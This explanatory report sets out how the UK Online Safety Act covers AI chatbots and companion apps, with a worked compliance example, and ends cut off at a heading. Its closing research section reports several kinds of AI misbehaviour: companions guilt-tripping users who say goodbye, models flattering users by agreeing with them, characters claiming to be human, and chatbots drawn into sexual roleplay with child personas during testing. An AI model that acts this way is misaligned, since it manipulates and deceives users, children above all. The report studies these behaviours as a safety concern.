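Erotic text doesn't require the Part 5 age checks, because section 79(4) excludes content consisting only of text. The exclusion still applies if the text comes with emojis, other symbols or a GIF that isn't pornographic. It covers a chatbot's written sexual roleplay as well as an erotic story published on a website, even though the chatbot adapts the story to each person.

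Erotic text alone doesn't bring a chatbot under the Act. Section 79 excludes text-only content, and Ofcom says in its explainer that the rules apply to pornographic "images, video or audio". The third condition in the same explainer, that a chatbot "cannot generate pornographic content", might suggest otherwise if read alone, because it doesn't mention the exclusion.

Adding a voice could change the result, because the exclusion covers an erotic scene that a chatbot types but not audio of the same words. Erotic text sent with a still picture may also fall outside the exclusion, since section 79(4) lists emojis, symbols and non-pornographic GIFs, but not photographs or drawings.

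Ofcom's test differs slightly from the statute. Ofcom looks at whether a chatbot can generate pornographic content, while section 80 applies where regulated pornographic content is published or displayed on the service. A provider might argue that an unused capability doesn't count, but that argument would fail as soon as a user got the chatbot to produce such an image. Testing what the chatbot will produce is therefore more useful than relying on terms of use that forbid pornographic content.

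Part 5 can apply to a provider even if another company built the image model. If a service is neither a user-to-user nor a search service, section 226 treats whoever controls what content appears on it as the provider. Anyone who makes an automated content-generating tool available on the service counts as controlling what the tool generates.

Under section 79(7), a pornographic image that a user generated or shared falls under Part 3 instead of Part 5 if other users can encounter it. A service with some images under each Part needs to comply with both.

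### Exemptions

The exemption most likely to help a small companion app is in paragraph 4 of Schedule 1 to the *Online Safety Act 2023*. It covers user-to-user services where people can communicate only by commenting on the provider's own content, rating it or reacting to it. An app whose only social feature is star ratings for the company's characters could qualify. It would lose the exemption if users could publish their own characters or, under paragraph 6, if it displayed pornographic content covered by Part 5 and had the necessary UK links.

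Paragraph 7 exempts a business's internal tools if the business is the provider and the tools are available only to a closed group, such as its staff and people authorised to use them for work. Paragraph 9 exempts services that public authorities provide solely in exercising public functions. A council's chatbot for questions about bin collections would probably qualify.

Paragraph 10 exempts a service provided for the purposes of education if its provider is legally responsible for that education or is a member of staff with safeguarding duties. The exemption applies to a chatbot that a school runs itself for lessons, but a commercial homework app doesn't qualify just because pupils use it in class, since the app company is the provider.

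A commercial chatbot with accounts managed by the school is harder to classify. Under section 226, the provider of a user-to-user service is whoever controls who can use the user-to-user part, which might be the school. The provider of a search service is whoever controls the search engine's operations, which is more likely to be the company. The school should ask the company whether it considers itself or the school to be the provider, and why.

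A service can be exempt without being safe for children. Ofcom says the education exemption exists because schools and childcare providers already have safeguarding duties and their own oversight bodies. It also says equivalent exemptions for internal business, public and education services apply under Part 5 and are listed in Schedule 9.

### Six cases

The results below assume that each service has UK links and no exemption applies. "Inference" means the result follows from the wording of the Act or Ofcom's general statements, but Ofcom hasn't stated it directly.

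| Service | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Private text-only companion | Outside the Act | Ofcom; inference if the text is erotic |
| Platform of shareable characters | User-to-user service, and replies from user-made characters are regulated | Ofcom |
| General assistant with web search | Search service, but only replies that use search are regulated as search content | Ofcom for this type of service; inference for a named product |
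| Chatbot inside a social network | Part of a user-to-user service; shared replies are regulated, private ones generally aren't | Ofcom; inference for public replies by the network's own bot |
| Companion that makes sexual images | Part 5 if the images stay private, Part 3 if other users can encounter them | Ofcom for each Part; inference for a mixed service |
| Grok inside X | User-to-user duties apply to images that users generate and share | Ofcom's investigation, with no final decision |
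| Standalone Grok | Part 3 doesn't reach the private creation of images; Part 5 may apply if they are pornographic | Ofcom |

**A private text-only companion.** In this hypothetical case, a 14-year-old talks every night to a character supplied by the app's company. The app has no web search, voice or picture generator, and other users cannot see the chat. It meets all three of Ofcom's conditions, so it is outside the Act even if the conversation turns to self-harm. Taylor Wessing reaches the same answer on the user-to-user question for Replika, which it compares to a game where players never meet. The result depends on the app's current features, so any update that adds search, sharing or sexual images would require a new assessment.

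On a **platform of shareable characters**, a user writes a character and puts it in a library, where strangers can talk to it. Ofcom had this kind of service in mind in its open letter. Taylor Wessing gives Girlfriend GPT as an example of a service that seems to qualify because it lets users share characters. Hiding the library from the home page wouldn't take such a platform outside the Act if users could still open each other's characters through a link. The provider would have to remove every feature that lets one user encounter another's content, and then check whether the rules on search or pornography still cover the service.

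**A general assistant with web search** is a search service, according to Ofcom's letter, if it searches several websites to answer a question. An optional search button should be enough, because section 229 covers a functionality that "enables" a person to search, but this is an inference. Applying the result to a particular product such as ChatGPT is also an inference. Taylor Wessing thinks ChatGPT's search function could be a search engine under the Act, but Ofcom declined to take a view on individual providers in its discussion paper on AI search. If users can also share their chats with each other on the assistant, it is a combined service.

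Ofcom's explainer says the Act covers a chatbot that forms part of a user-to-user service, such as a social network. That doesn't make a private chat with the network's own bot user-generated content. If a teenager asks the bot about dieting, the reply is generally outside Part 3 when only the teenager reads it, but it becomes user-generated content if the teenager posts it to a group. Taylor Wessing accepts that the provider may need to consider the bot in its risk assessment, but doubts that the safety duties apply to what the provider's own bot writes.

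**A companion that makes sexual images.** Part 5 applies if only the person who asked for an image can see it. Ofcom has already used Part 5 against a service with AI image tools. Ofcom's *Investigation whether Itai Tech Ltd has failed to comply* records its finding that the company failed to comply with section 81, the age-check duty. The company's tools let users edit pictures to make people appear naked, according to BBC News' *Deepfake 'nudify' site fined £55,000 over lack of age checks*. That service wasn't a companion, but section 79 applies in the same way to a companion that generates pornographic images on request.

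Ofcom cited different duties when it investigated Novi, the company behind the AI character site Joi.com. *Investigation into Novi Ltd’s compliance* (2026) cites the Part 3 duties in sections 12 and 36, not section 81. That suggests Ofcom was treating Joi.com as a user-to-user service, although the notice doesn't identify the feature that made it one. The notice opens an investigation and isn't a finding, so it doesn't settle how to classify similar sites.

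**Grok inside X and standalone Grok.** People can use Grok, xAI's AI chatbot, through an account on X or as a separate service. On X, users could create sexualised images of real people with Grok and share them with others. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) covers these images and relies on user-to-user duties because users could share them. A final decision might clarify when a public reply from a platform's own chatbot is user-generated content.

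For the standalone service, Ofcom said it was "currently unable to investigate the creation of illegal images" in this case. It was still considering whether to investigate xAI under the rules on age checks for pornography. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) also attributes the different treatment to the current scope of the Act, which ministers propose to widen.

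The Act can still cover standalone Grok. Ofcom's statement was about creating illegal images, and in it Ofcom said that chatbot images are covered if people can share them with other users of the chatbot. Under the reasoning in Ofcom's open letter, Grok would also count as a search service when it searches several websites to answer a question, even though the Act might not cover an image it created a minute later.

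## What a covered service must do to protect children

If a chatbot is a user-to-user or search service, or part of one, its provider has six things to do, roughly in this order:

1. Assess the risk that users will encounter illegal content.
2. Work out whether children are likely to use the service.
3. If they are, assess the risks to them from legal but harmful content.
4. Put safety measures in place.
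5. Give people a way to report content and complain.
6. Keep records and review all of this regularly.

A chatbot covered by the Act only because it produces pornographic images, video or audio has fewer duties, described below. Schedule 3 to the Act gives a new service three months to complete steps 1 and 2, and another three for step 3 if children are likely to use it. Providers can't put any of this off until ministers change the law. In an open letter from Ofcom, *Safety duties remain in force and Ofcom expects full compliance*, Griffiths (2026) told them that the government's plans had not affected their current obligations.

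User-to-user and search services go through the same steps, but the search duties are weaker in places.

| | User-to-user service | Search service |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | Sections 9 and 11 | Sections 26 and 28 |
| The most serious illegal content | Prevent users from encountering it | Minimise the risk that they encounter it |
| The content most harmful to children | Prevent children of any age from encountering it | Minimise the risk that they encounter it |
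| Highly effective age assurance | Compulsory if the service allows that content | Not compulsory |
| Explaining the protections | In the terms of service | In a publicly available statement |
| Reporting and complaints | Sections 20 and 21 | Sections 31 and 32 |

The weaker wording suits a traditional search engine, which can hide a page on someone else's website but can't delete it. It suits an AI assistant less well, because the provider can filter the whole answer before anyone reads it.

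### Illegal content

Ofcom's *Statement* (2024) on illegal harms introduced a four-step method for assessing the risk of illegal content. The provider identifies the kinds of illegal content it has to consider, judges how likely and how harmful each would be on its service, chooses and records its measures, and keeps the assessment up to date. The provider gives each kind of content a risk level, from negligible to high. Many measures in Ofcom's codes apply only to services with a medium or high risk of a particular harm, so a provider that rates its risks too low will also miss measures it should apply.

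Woodhouse lists terrorism, child sexual exploitation and abuse, and drugs and weapons offences among the "priority offences" that companies must tackle proactively. For an AI companion, the obvious ones to start with are encouraging suicide, grooming and child sexual abuse images. Encouraging serious self-harm is now a priority offence too. In its *Statement* on that change, Ofcom told providers to consider the factors in its risk profiles when they assess suicide and self-harm content.

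Many offences depend on what a person intended, which is a problem when a model wrote the words. Under section 192 of the Act, the relevant conduct and state of mind are those of whoever may be assumed to control the bot or tool. If a user publishes a character with instructions to encourage self-harm, the person in control is presumably that user. It is much less clear whose intention counts when a harmless character starts encouraging self-harm after two hours of conversation.

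### Whether children are likely to use the service

This step is the children's access assessment. Lazarus (2026), a presentation on the children's duties, divides it into two questions:

- Can children normally access the service, or part of it?
- Does it have a significant number of child users, or is it the kind of service likely to attract them?

A provider can conclude that children can't access its service only if it uses age checks that keep them out. A minimum age in the terms of service doesn't count. Under section 35, the number of children can be significant in proportion to the service's total UK users, so an app can't rule itself out just because it is small.

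If both answers are yes, the provider must assess the risks to children. If either is no, it must repeat the access assessment within a year, or sooner if it plans a significant change or learns that more children are using the service. If it never carries out an access assessment, the Act treats the service as one that children are likely to use.

Ofcom's November survey makes it harder for a companion provider to assume that children aren't interested, but the provider still needs evidence about its own app.

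### The classes of content harmful to children

The children's risk assessment covers three classes of content. The examples below assume that the reply is regulated content, for instance because it comes from a character that another user published.

| Class | What it includes | What a user-to-user service must do | Example in a chatbot conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary priority content | Pornography, and content promoting suicide, self-harm or eating disorders | Prevent children of any age from encountering it | A 14-year-old says she has skipped lunch all week. The character praises her and offers to help her hide it from her parents. |
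| Priority content | Violence, hate and abuse, bullying, harmful substances, dangerous stunts and challenges | Protect children in the age groups it judges to be at risk | A "daredevil" character urges a 12-year-old to try a stunt that is likely to injure him badly. |
| Non-designated content | Anything else that presents a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children | The same, for the kinds its risk assessment has identified | A character tells a lonely 15-year-old night after night that nothing will get better. |

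A conversation about one of these subjects isn't automatically harmful content. Suicide content, for example, means content that encourages, promotes or gives instructions for suicide. A reply that takes a child's distress seriously and gives a helpline number does none of those things, but a filter that blocks every mention of suicide would block it too.

Written sexual roleplay isn't primary priority content, because section 61, much like Part 5, excludes text-only pornography. A provider that finds the necessary risk of harm to children may still have to treat such roleplay as non-designated content. Ministers propose a separate minimum age of 18 for romantic companions.

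Ofcom has identified two kinds of non-designated content so far, both described in its *Volume 2* on the causes and effects of online harms to children. "Body stigma content" stigmatises body types or physical features, and "depression content" promotes depression, hopelessness and despair. Ofcom included them partly because of the effect of encountering them in large amounts. It was thinking of services that show one child many posts, but a companion that returns to the same theme every evening could have a similar effect.

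Reed Smith reports that in October 2026 Ofcom recommended making body stigma content and depression content priority content. At present a provider's safety duties cover non-designated content only if its own assessment has identified it, so providers have an incentive to assess carelessly. The change would remove that incentive for these two kinds of content. Ofcom did not recommend a new category for AI chatbot content, because new legislation may deal with it.

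### Assessing the risks to children

Under section 11, the provider has to assess each kind of harmful content separately and consider children in different age groups. It must also consider how the service's features, its algorithms and the ways people use it affect the risk, including anything that affects how much children use the service. Ofcom's *Children's Register of Risks* collects the evidence on each kind of content and is the natural starting point, but it doesn't cover how a provider's own characters behave.

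If the assessment finds non-designated content, the provider must notify Ofcom of the kinds it found and how often they occur.

A provider must also assess a significant change before making it. Ofcom's *Online safety industry bulletin March 2026* (2026) called for "an end to product testing on children" and required platforms to confirm that they assess significant updates before releasing them. Replacing a chatbot's underlying model could be a significant change even if the app looks the same, because the new model may respond differently to every character's instructions.

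### Safety measures and the codes

Ofcom (2026) counted 50 measures in its children's codes in March, but no provider needs to adopt them all, because which measures apply depends on a service's type, size and risks. Ofcom's *Codes at a glance* shows which measures apply to which providers. For example, only large user-to-user services, those with more than 7 million monthly UK users, need their most senior governing body to review risk management every year.

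A provider can choose other measures instead. Ofcom's *Quick guide to Protection of Children Codes* says that a provider that does so must record what it has done and how this fulfils the duty. The government's *Explanatory memorandum draft amendments No 2 to the Illegal Content Codes* says that the provider must also show that its alternative is as effective. This option matters for chatbots because Ofcom designed many of its measures for posts, feeds and lists of search results.

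The table below is an inference from how the measures work. Ofcom has not classified them this way.

| Measure | How well it fits generated replies |
|---|---|
| Governance, staff training and clear terms | Well, because none of these depends on the form of the content |
| Highly effective age assurance | Well. It can control access to the whole chatbot, to some characters or to a feature such as picture generation |
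| Reporting and complaints | Well, if users can report a single reply along with the conversation around it |
| Crisis information for people searching about suicide | Well. An assistant can show it beside the answer |
| Reviewing and removing content | Well for published characters, badly for private replies, which the child has already read |
| Hash matching | Well for uploaded or reposted pictures, badly for new ones |
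| Keeping harmful content out of recommendations | Presupposes a feed, but suits a home page that suggests characters |
| Blocking users, turning off comments, declining group chats | Presupposes other people, and does nothing about a character's replies |
| Filtering search results and suggestions | Presupposes a list of results, though an assistant could filter its sources before it writes an answer |

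Hash matching software, for example, compares files with a database of known illegal material. It can catch an old image that someone uploads again, but not one that a companion has just generated, because the new image isn't in the database.

The most useful protection against a harmful private reply is probably a filter that checks the reply before the user sees it, along with tests of how often the filter fails. A provider that relies only on removing content after someone reports it may follow a code measure but do little for the child in the conversation. Following the code also does not excuse a poor risk assessment, because risk assessment is a separate duty under section 11.

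### What the Additional Safety Measures add

The date on Ofcom's *Statement* (2025) on Additional Safety Measures is misleading. Ofcom opened a consultation on the measures in June 2025 but published its final decisions, at the same web address, on 16 November 2026. Ministers laid the changes before Parliament the same day. DCMS's *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2026) contains drafts of four amended codes and a new code on technology that proactively detects illegal content.

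The changes are not yet in force. In *Updates to Ofcom’s Online Safety Codes of Practice*, the minister's statement to Parliament, Murray (2026) explains that either House can object during a 40-day scrutiny period. If neither does, Ofcom may issue the codes, and the measures take effect 21 days later. In *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*, Martin (2026) expects that to happen in February 2027.

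Ofcom's final measures recommend that relevant services:

- use technology to detect child sexual abuse images that nobody has previously identified, as well as known ones;
- ban users who generate, share or upload child sexual exploitation and abuse content;
- keep suspected illegal content, including suicide and self-harm content, out of children's recommendations while moderators assess it;
- use highly effective age assurance to find the accounts that need protection from grooming, unless they give every account that protection;
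- use hash matching against terrorist material;
- have a proportionate policy for penalising users who share illegal content or content harmful to children.

The measure on bans uses the word "generate", which suggests that a user of a covered companion platform could be banned for getting a character to produce abuse images, even without posting them. The detection measure is narrower. Martin reports that it applies to large platforms and only to content that users share publicly, so it would cover a character's public picture but probably not an image in a private chat.

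The bans have exceptions for victims and potentially for people who promptly report unwanted images. This should help if someone sends a user abuse images to get that user banned.

Ofcom dropped two of its June 2025 proposals for now. One would have restricted how people interact with children's livestreams. Ofcom considers this unnecessary given the planned ban on social media for under-16s. The other would have made platforms detect fraud automatically. Martin reports that Ofcom was highly confident only in tools that detect child sexual abuse images. Murray says Ofcom will consult in spring 2027 on using proactive technology against more harms, so a companion provider shouldn't expect a code measure on automatically detecting self-harm encouragement before then.

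Two other measures from the same package are already in force. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) on intimate image abuse recommended hash matching against intimate images shared without consent, and Reed Smith dates the resulting code change to 30 September. Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal Content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) applies this measure to images that users generate as well as those they upload or share. Under the second measure, in force since 2 November, certain services should have a written plan for a crisis, meaning a serious threat to public safety linked to a surge in harmful content.

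So many amendments in a year make it easy to use the wrong version. One consolidated edition of Ofcom's *Protection of Children Code of Practice for user-to-user services* has a warning on its cover that it is not in force. A provider should check for such a warning before basing a compliance plan on a code.

### Highly effective age assurance

Ofcom's *Age assurance duties under the Online Safety Act* (2024) sets four criteria for an age check:

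- It is technically accurate, meaning that it correctly determines age in laboratory tests.
- It is robust, so it also works in real conditions, and the provider has dealt with workarounds that children could easily use.
- It is reliable, which means that it gives reproducible results from trustworthy evidence.
- It is fair, and so avoids or minimises bias against particular groups.

Ofcom accepts that open banking, matching a face to photo ID, facial age estimation, checks by mobile network operators, credit card checks, digital identity services and email-based age estimation can meet this standard. A service can't meet it by asking users to tick a box or type in a date of birth, by banning children in its terms, or by taking a debit card payment, since children can have debit cards.

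The list isn't exhaustive, but a provider that uses another method must be able to prove to Ofcom with "reliable and compelling evidence" that it works, according to Ofcom's *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026).

Even a listed method fails if the provider sets it up badly. Facial age estimation has a margin of error, so Ofcom expects providers to use a "challenge age" above 18. Anyone who appears younger than the challenge age has to prove their age in another way. Suppose a system's errors follow a normal distribution around the true age with a standard deviation of three years. About 37% of 17-year-olds would get through with a pass mark of 18, compared with about 0.4% with a challenge age of 25. Most adults under 25 would then need a second check.

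Ofcom also expects facial checks to include liveness detection, which confirms that the camera is seeing a real person and not a photograph. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* found that some services had left out one of these steps, and that some systems may have missed large numbers of children. *Age assurance*, a summary of the report by the law firm Wiggin, lists Ofcom's other suggestions, such as repeating checks over time and letting users appeal.

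Ofcom's *Vet your vendor* (2026) makes clear that a provider that buys an age check from another company is still responsible for the whole process. It also gives providers questions to ask the companies that sell these checks.

A companion service should complete the age check before a visitor can see any pornography or other content harmful to children, including a gallery of explicit character pictures on the front page. It also shouldn't permit content that encourages children to get round the check. That could include a user-made character that explains how to do it with a virtual private network, software that can make a user appear to be in another country.

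A user-to-user service that children are likely to use must use highly effective age assurance if it allows any kind of primary priority content. Section 12 lets a service avoid this requirement for a particular kind of content by prohibiting that content for all users in its terms. The service must still prevent children from encountering the content, so a ban that the provider doesn't enforce is not enough. Ofcom's code also recommends age checks in some cases where the Act doesn't require them, such as when a service recommends content and has a medium or high risk of primary priority content.

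Many providers do not seem to meet this standard. In an Ofcom survey of 125 services, which Reed Smith summarises, only 41% said they used a method from Ofcom's list. The survey isn't representative, and some of those services may not have needed such a check.

### The separate duty on services that publish pornography

Under section 81, a service that publishes its own pornographic content must use age verification or age estimation to ensure that children are "not normally able" to encounter it. The duty has no exception for small services and doesn't depend on a finding that children are likely to visit. Ofcom's *Statement* on age assurance confirmed that the duty applies to certain generative AI tools.

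The provider must also keep a written record of the checks it uses and how it considered users' privacy in choosing them, and publish a summary. Ofcom's *Guidance on highly effective age assurance and other Part 5 duties* gives advice on meeting these requirements. Its standard for age checks is the same as the one for user-to-user services.

A service covered only by Part 5 doesn't have to assess the risk of self-harm content or give users a way to report a reply. If a 17-year-old gets past its age check, the Act gives them no further protection on that service.

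### Reporting, complaints and records

Under section 20, people must be able to easily report illegal content and, on services that children are likely to use, content harmful to children. This includes people who don't use the service themselves, such as the parent of a child who does, so a companion app shouldn't put its only reporting button behind a login.

The complaints procedure must also cover the provider's conduct, including a failure to meet its duties or an age check that wrongly classifies an adult as a child. A useful report about a chatbot includes the earlier messages, because a moderator can't interpret a reply such as "You should do it" without them. Sending them exposes a private conversation, so the app should show the user what it will send.

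The provider must keep a written record of every risk assessment, including how it carried out the assessment and what it found. It must also record which code measures it uses and explain any alternatives. These records are the best protection for a provider whose safeguards don't resemble anything in the codes, which may be the case for a filter on private replies.

### A worked example

Suppose a companion app has 200,000 monthly UK users. Users can write characters, publish them in a library of 40,000 and comment on other people's. All conversations with characters are private. The home page recommends characters, and the app can generate pictures, including explicit ones. The terms set a minimum age of 18, and new users tick a box to confirm they meet it. Because users can share characters, the app is a user-to-user service.

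To check for illegal content, the company starts with a year of user reports, its moderation logs and Ofcom's risk profiles. It then tests the 200 most popular characters and 200 others chosen at random, steering each conversation towards suicide and self-harm. For child sexual abuse images, it relies on logs of blocked requests rather than trying to generate them, since making them is a crime.

None of the 200 random characters encourages self-harm. When a random sample contains no failures, the true rate could still be as high as about three divided by the sample size, which here is 1.5%, or 600 characters in the library. Several popular characters do fail the test, and the logs contain attempts to make nude pictures of classmates. The company therefore rates suicide and self-harm as high risk and intimate image abuse as medium. It also rates grooming as medium because adults can talk to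 teenagers in the comments.

**Child users.** The tick box doesn't stop children from accessing the service. Use rises sharply after school on weekdays and falls during exams. A trial of age estimation on a sample of users suggests that 6% are under 18, which would be 12,000 children. The company would struggle to argue that this number is insignificant.

The provider could now use highly effective age assurance to keep out everyone under 18. If the checks worked, it could repeat the access assessment and the children's duties would no longer apply, though it would still have its illegal content duties. Or it could openly admit teenagers and make the app suitable for them. It can't lawfully keep calling the app adults-only while admitting 12,000 children unless it also meets the children's duties.

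**Risks to children.** The company decides to admit users aged 13 and over. Its testers pose as children of different ages and hold long conversations as well as asking single questions, because a character's earlier messages affect its later ones. They find "diet coach" characters that promote extreme food restriction, which is primary priority content. They also find characters that constantly express hopelessness, which the company classes as depression content and notifies Ofcom about.

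**Safety measures.** The company bans suicide, self-harm and eating disorder content for everyone, reviews characters before publication and adds a filter that checks replies before users see them. It still allows explicit pictures, so it needs highly effective age assurance for those. It chooses facial age estimation with a challenge age of 25, and offers photo ID as the alternative. Users who haven't shown they are adults get the teenage version, which has no explicit pictures, messages from strangers or recommendations of risky characters.

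A strict filter setting blocks more harmful replies but also cuts off children who want to talk about feeling low. Before choosing a setting, the company uses a set of test conversations to measure how often the filter misses harmful replies and how often it blocks acceptable ones, and it records the reasons for its choice. It also adds a report button to every reply and assigns staff to read the reports.

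An official or journalist who sees the company's records could judge the work by checking for the evidence in the table and for signs that it is missing.

| Step | Evidence to expect | Signs of a poor assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal content | Reports, logs and tests of real characters | Every risk is "low", or the text predates the picture generator |
| Child users | Usage patterns, age estimates, complaints from parents | The company relies on its terms or a tick box |
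| Risks to children | Separate findings for each kind of content and age group | One rating covers all children, or testers asked only single questions |
| Safety measures | Error rates for the filter before and after launch | The company has a filter but no record of how often it fails |
| Age checks | Results from real use, and action on workarounds | The only evidence is the vendor's own accuracy figure |
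| Reports and complaints | Response times and changes made as a result | Users can report a character but not a reply |

Six months later, the company wants to let users talk to characters aloud. It has to assess the change before launch, and its existing tests won't be enough because its filter checks text and children may talk for longer, or more freely, than they type. Sexual roleplay could also lose the exclusion for text-only content once a character speaks it. If so, the company would have to put that part of the voice feature behind its age check.

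## What risks AI companions pose and which of them the Act reaches

The filter in the worked example checks one reply at a time. It should stop a character from praising a child for skipping meals, but it would probably let through "Don't go yet, I get so lonely without you", because the Act's lists of harmful content don't cover anything in that sentence. A child who reads messages like that every evening may still find it harder to close the app.

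Ofcom's discussion paper, *Artificial Intimacy*, highlights research on AI companions that put emotional pressure on people who try to leave. It also raises concerns about companions that agree too much with their users.

The paper also reports that half of the British adults who had interacted with an AI character felt emotionally connected to it. Among recent chatbot users aged 13 to 17, 35% had tried roleplay with a chatbot at some point, and 69% of users aged 8 to 17 felt supported by the one they used. Children of the Digital Age's *Do Children Really Understand That AI Cannot Feel?* (2026) points out that these figures describe different groups and can't show how many children become attached. Feeling supported also doesn't mean that the support benefited the child. The 69% is more than seven times the share who gave company as a reason for using a chatbot, so much of the support may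 be help with homework.

Most features that could make a companion risky also have a harmless use.

| Design feature | What it can offer a child | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of earlier chats | Replies that fit the child's situation | The child takes remembered details as a sign that someone cares |
| A persona | Imaginative play, or practice at conversation | The child believes the character has feelings |
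| Constant availability | Comfort when nobody else is around | The child stops turning to other people |
| Agreement with the user | Reassurance | The child becomes less willing to admit a mistake |
| Prompts to stay or return | A reminder to finish a task | The child feels guilty about leaving |

Researchers have run experiments on chatbots agreeing with users and prompting them to stay. There is less evidence on how chatbots' memory, personas and constant availability affect children over time.

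### Agreement with the user

In a study published in *Science* in March 2026, Cheng and colleagues compared 11 AI models with human respondents. On average, the models supported users' actions 49% more often than people did, according to Children of the Digital Age's *What Happens When AI Always Tells Children They Are Right?* (2026). For example, if people took the user's side in 40 cases out of 100, the models would have done so in about 60.

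The researchers also ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. Those who talked to an excessively agreeable AI became more convinced that they were right and less willing to take steps to settle a disagreement. They also tended to trust and prefer the AI that agreed with them. A company that adjusts its companion to please users could therefore unintentionally make its advice worse.

Making a model warmer can have a similar effect, and warmth is a large part of what companion makers sell. Ibrahim and colleagues trained five models to respond more warmly and reported the results in *Nature* in April 2026. The warmer versions were about 40% more likely than the originals to agree with incorrect beliefs, and their error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher across the tasks tested.

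Another set of five studies, with 3,075 participants in all, included a three-week experiment on repeated conversations with agreeable AI. Participants became less satisfied with their interactions with other people and more inclined to ask AI for advice. By the end, they were almost as likely to take a personal problem to the AI as to close friends and family. This is some of the most direct evidence that a chatbot can displace human support, but the experiment was short and tested agreeable AI in general rather than companion apps used by children.

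### Pressure to stay

De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School tested how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. *How AI Companions Can Emotionally Manipulate Children* (Children of the Digital Age, 2026) gives the share of farewell replies containing at least one form of emotional manipulation, such as guilt or a hint that the user was about to miss something.

| App | Manipulative replies to a farewell |
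|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish, a wellness chatbot | 0% |

The average for the first five apps is 37.4%. These results are from 2025, and the companies may have changed their products since. If the rates still held, a child who said goodbye to a Replika companion once a day would face this kind of pressure about twice a week.

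The team also ran experiments with 3,458 American adults. In the largest effect they found, people sent 16 times as many further messages after a manipulative farewell as after an ordinary one. Most people presumably send few messages after an ordinary goodbye, so even this may be a short exchange. The experiments show that the technique can keep adults talking, but they don't show that it harms them, and they included no children.

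De Freitas has since proposed an explanation called "caregiving system capture". People may become attached to a companion because they believe it needs their care, as well as because it supports them. Children of the Digital Age compares this to the Tamagotchi, a 1990s electronic pet that children checked constantly although it could do very little. Unlike a Tamagotchi, a companion can tell a child that it will be lonely.

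### What children believe about companions

A line about loneliness will probably affect a child more if the child thinks the companion has feelings. *Do AI Companions Understand?* (McStay and Bakir, 2026) reports a November 2025 survey of 1,009 UK companion users aged 13 to 18, most of whom said AI companions could think or understand. Everyone in the sample already used companions, so the result may not apply to teenagers who don't.

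Younger children seem to give chatbots some human qualities but not others. In Rosada and Krämer's study of German primary school pupils, a child might think a chatbot understood instructions but couldn't feel pain. Most of the pupils believed it really wanted to help, but they were less sure that it could keep a secret.

Voice may make it harder for children to judge how a chatbot differs from a person. Xu and colleagues had 119 children aged four to eight do a storytelling activity with a chatbot, an adult in the room, or an adult they could only hear through a speaker. Children of the Digital Age reports that the children saw less capacity for feeling in the chatbot than in the adult they could see. The contrast was less clear when they could only hear the adult. A provider adding speech to a companion, like the company in the worked example, should therefore test whether children understand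 what they are talking to.

Some companions give misleading answers when users ask whether they are human. Phillips asked several in November 2026 and reported their answers in *The Ticker Tape*. One character on Character.AI replied "Yes, I am", and another, playing Oscar Wilde, claimed to be "quite human". A companion on Nastia, a different site, said it was not quite human but felt "very much alive". A few chats can't show how common such answers are. An adult would probably see the Wilde reply as part of the act, but an eight-year-old might not.

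### Loneliness and dependence

Some of the evidence that companions help comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, a 2024 working paper by De Freitas and colleagues that Autonomy cites. De Freitas also worked on the research into manipulation. The two findings are compatible, since an app can comfort a lonely person and also make it hard for them to leave. Autonomy concludes that companions offer cheap, accessible support that may relieve loneliness, but it also cites studies on the risks of dependency and distorted ideas about relationships. Its own survey covered only adults aged 18 to 24.

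Some heavy users show signs of dependence. The AI Security Institute looked at a Reddit forum for Character.AI users and found that Character.AI outages led to large numbers of posts describing withdrawal symptoms, such as anxiety and depression. People who post about a companion app are likely to be among its keenest users, so the posts can't be used to estimate how common dependence is.

Web traffic gives a rough idea of how widely AI companions are used. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025) estimated that companion platforms received between 46 million and 91 million visits a month from the UK, compared with 67.3 million for Instagram. The Instagram figure probably leaves out its mobile app, so compan
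platforms are probably far less popular than Instagram. The number of visits is also larger than the number of users. Someone who opens a site twice a day makes about 60 visits a month, so fewer than 800,000 such users would account for 46 million visits. The figures don't show how many visitors are children.

Romantic and sexual sites received 44% of the UK visits, compared with 30% worldwide. But users spent less time per session on those sites, and returned to them less, than on mixed-use companions, which combine romance with coaching or mental health support. If longer sessions and more return visits indicate attachment, the risk of dependence may be greater on mixed-use companions than on the sexual sites that the Act's age checks for pornography target.

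The average session worldwide lasted only 3.5 minutes. This doesn't rule out dependence, because when most sessions are short, a few people can talk for hours without raising the average much.

### Harmful replies

Researchers can test a chatbot for harmful replies by posing as a particular kind of user. In April 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta's chatbots would take part in romantic and sexual roleplay with users, including children. The Star's *Regulation of AI chatbots is muddled and confused, UK charity warns* (2025) adds that Meta called the testing manipulative and unrepresentative, but changed its products afterwards. Meta's objection is relevant to how often children would see such replies in ordinary use, but for a safety assessment it also matters that the chatbots could produce them.

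Age rules alone don't seem to be enough. Internet Matters found that children still encountered harmful responses on chatbots whose providers knew the children's ages and prohibited unsuitable content. Two in five child users, and half of vulnerable child users, had no concerns about following a chatbot's advice.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism, ran 180 test conversations with ten AI systems about antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants, and assessed 1,800 replies. About one in 30 replies from mainstream systems was high-risk, according to Children of the Digital Age. Companions did worse than general-purpose assistants, and harmful replies became more likely as a conversation went on. The harmful replies tended to support conspiracy theories and seldom encouraged violence directly.

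If each reply independently had a one in 30 chance of being high-risk, a conversation of ten replies would have a 29% chance of containing at least one high-risk reply. In practice, high-risk replies probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower that figure. The researchers also chose hateful topics, so the rate doesn't apply to chats about ordinary subjects. Still, the result supports using long test conversations, as in the worked example.

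Ofcom is doing its own tests of ChatGPT, Grok, Snapchat's My AI and Talkie. Its researchers planned to set up accounts for fictional users aged 13 to 17, and others for adults, and to record how each service handles sign-up, conversation and safety controls. They expected to finish by the end of 2026 and publish soon afterwards. Comparing the two sets of accounts should show whether a service treats a 14-year-old differently from an adult. Talkie is a useful choice because it had a 57% rate of manipulative farewells in the Harvard tests.

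### Which risks the Act reaches

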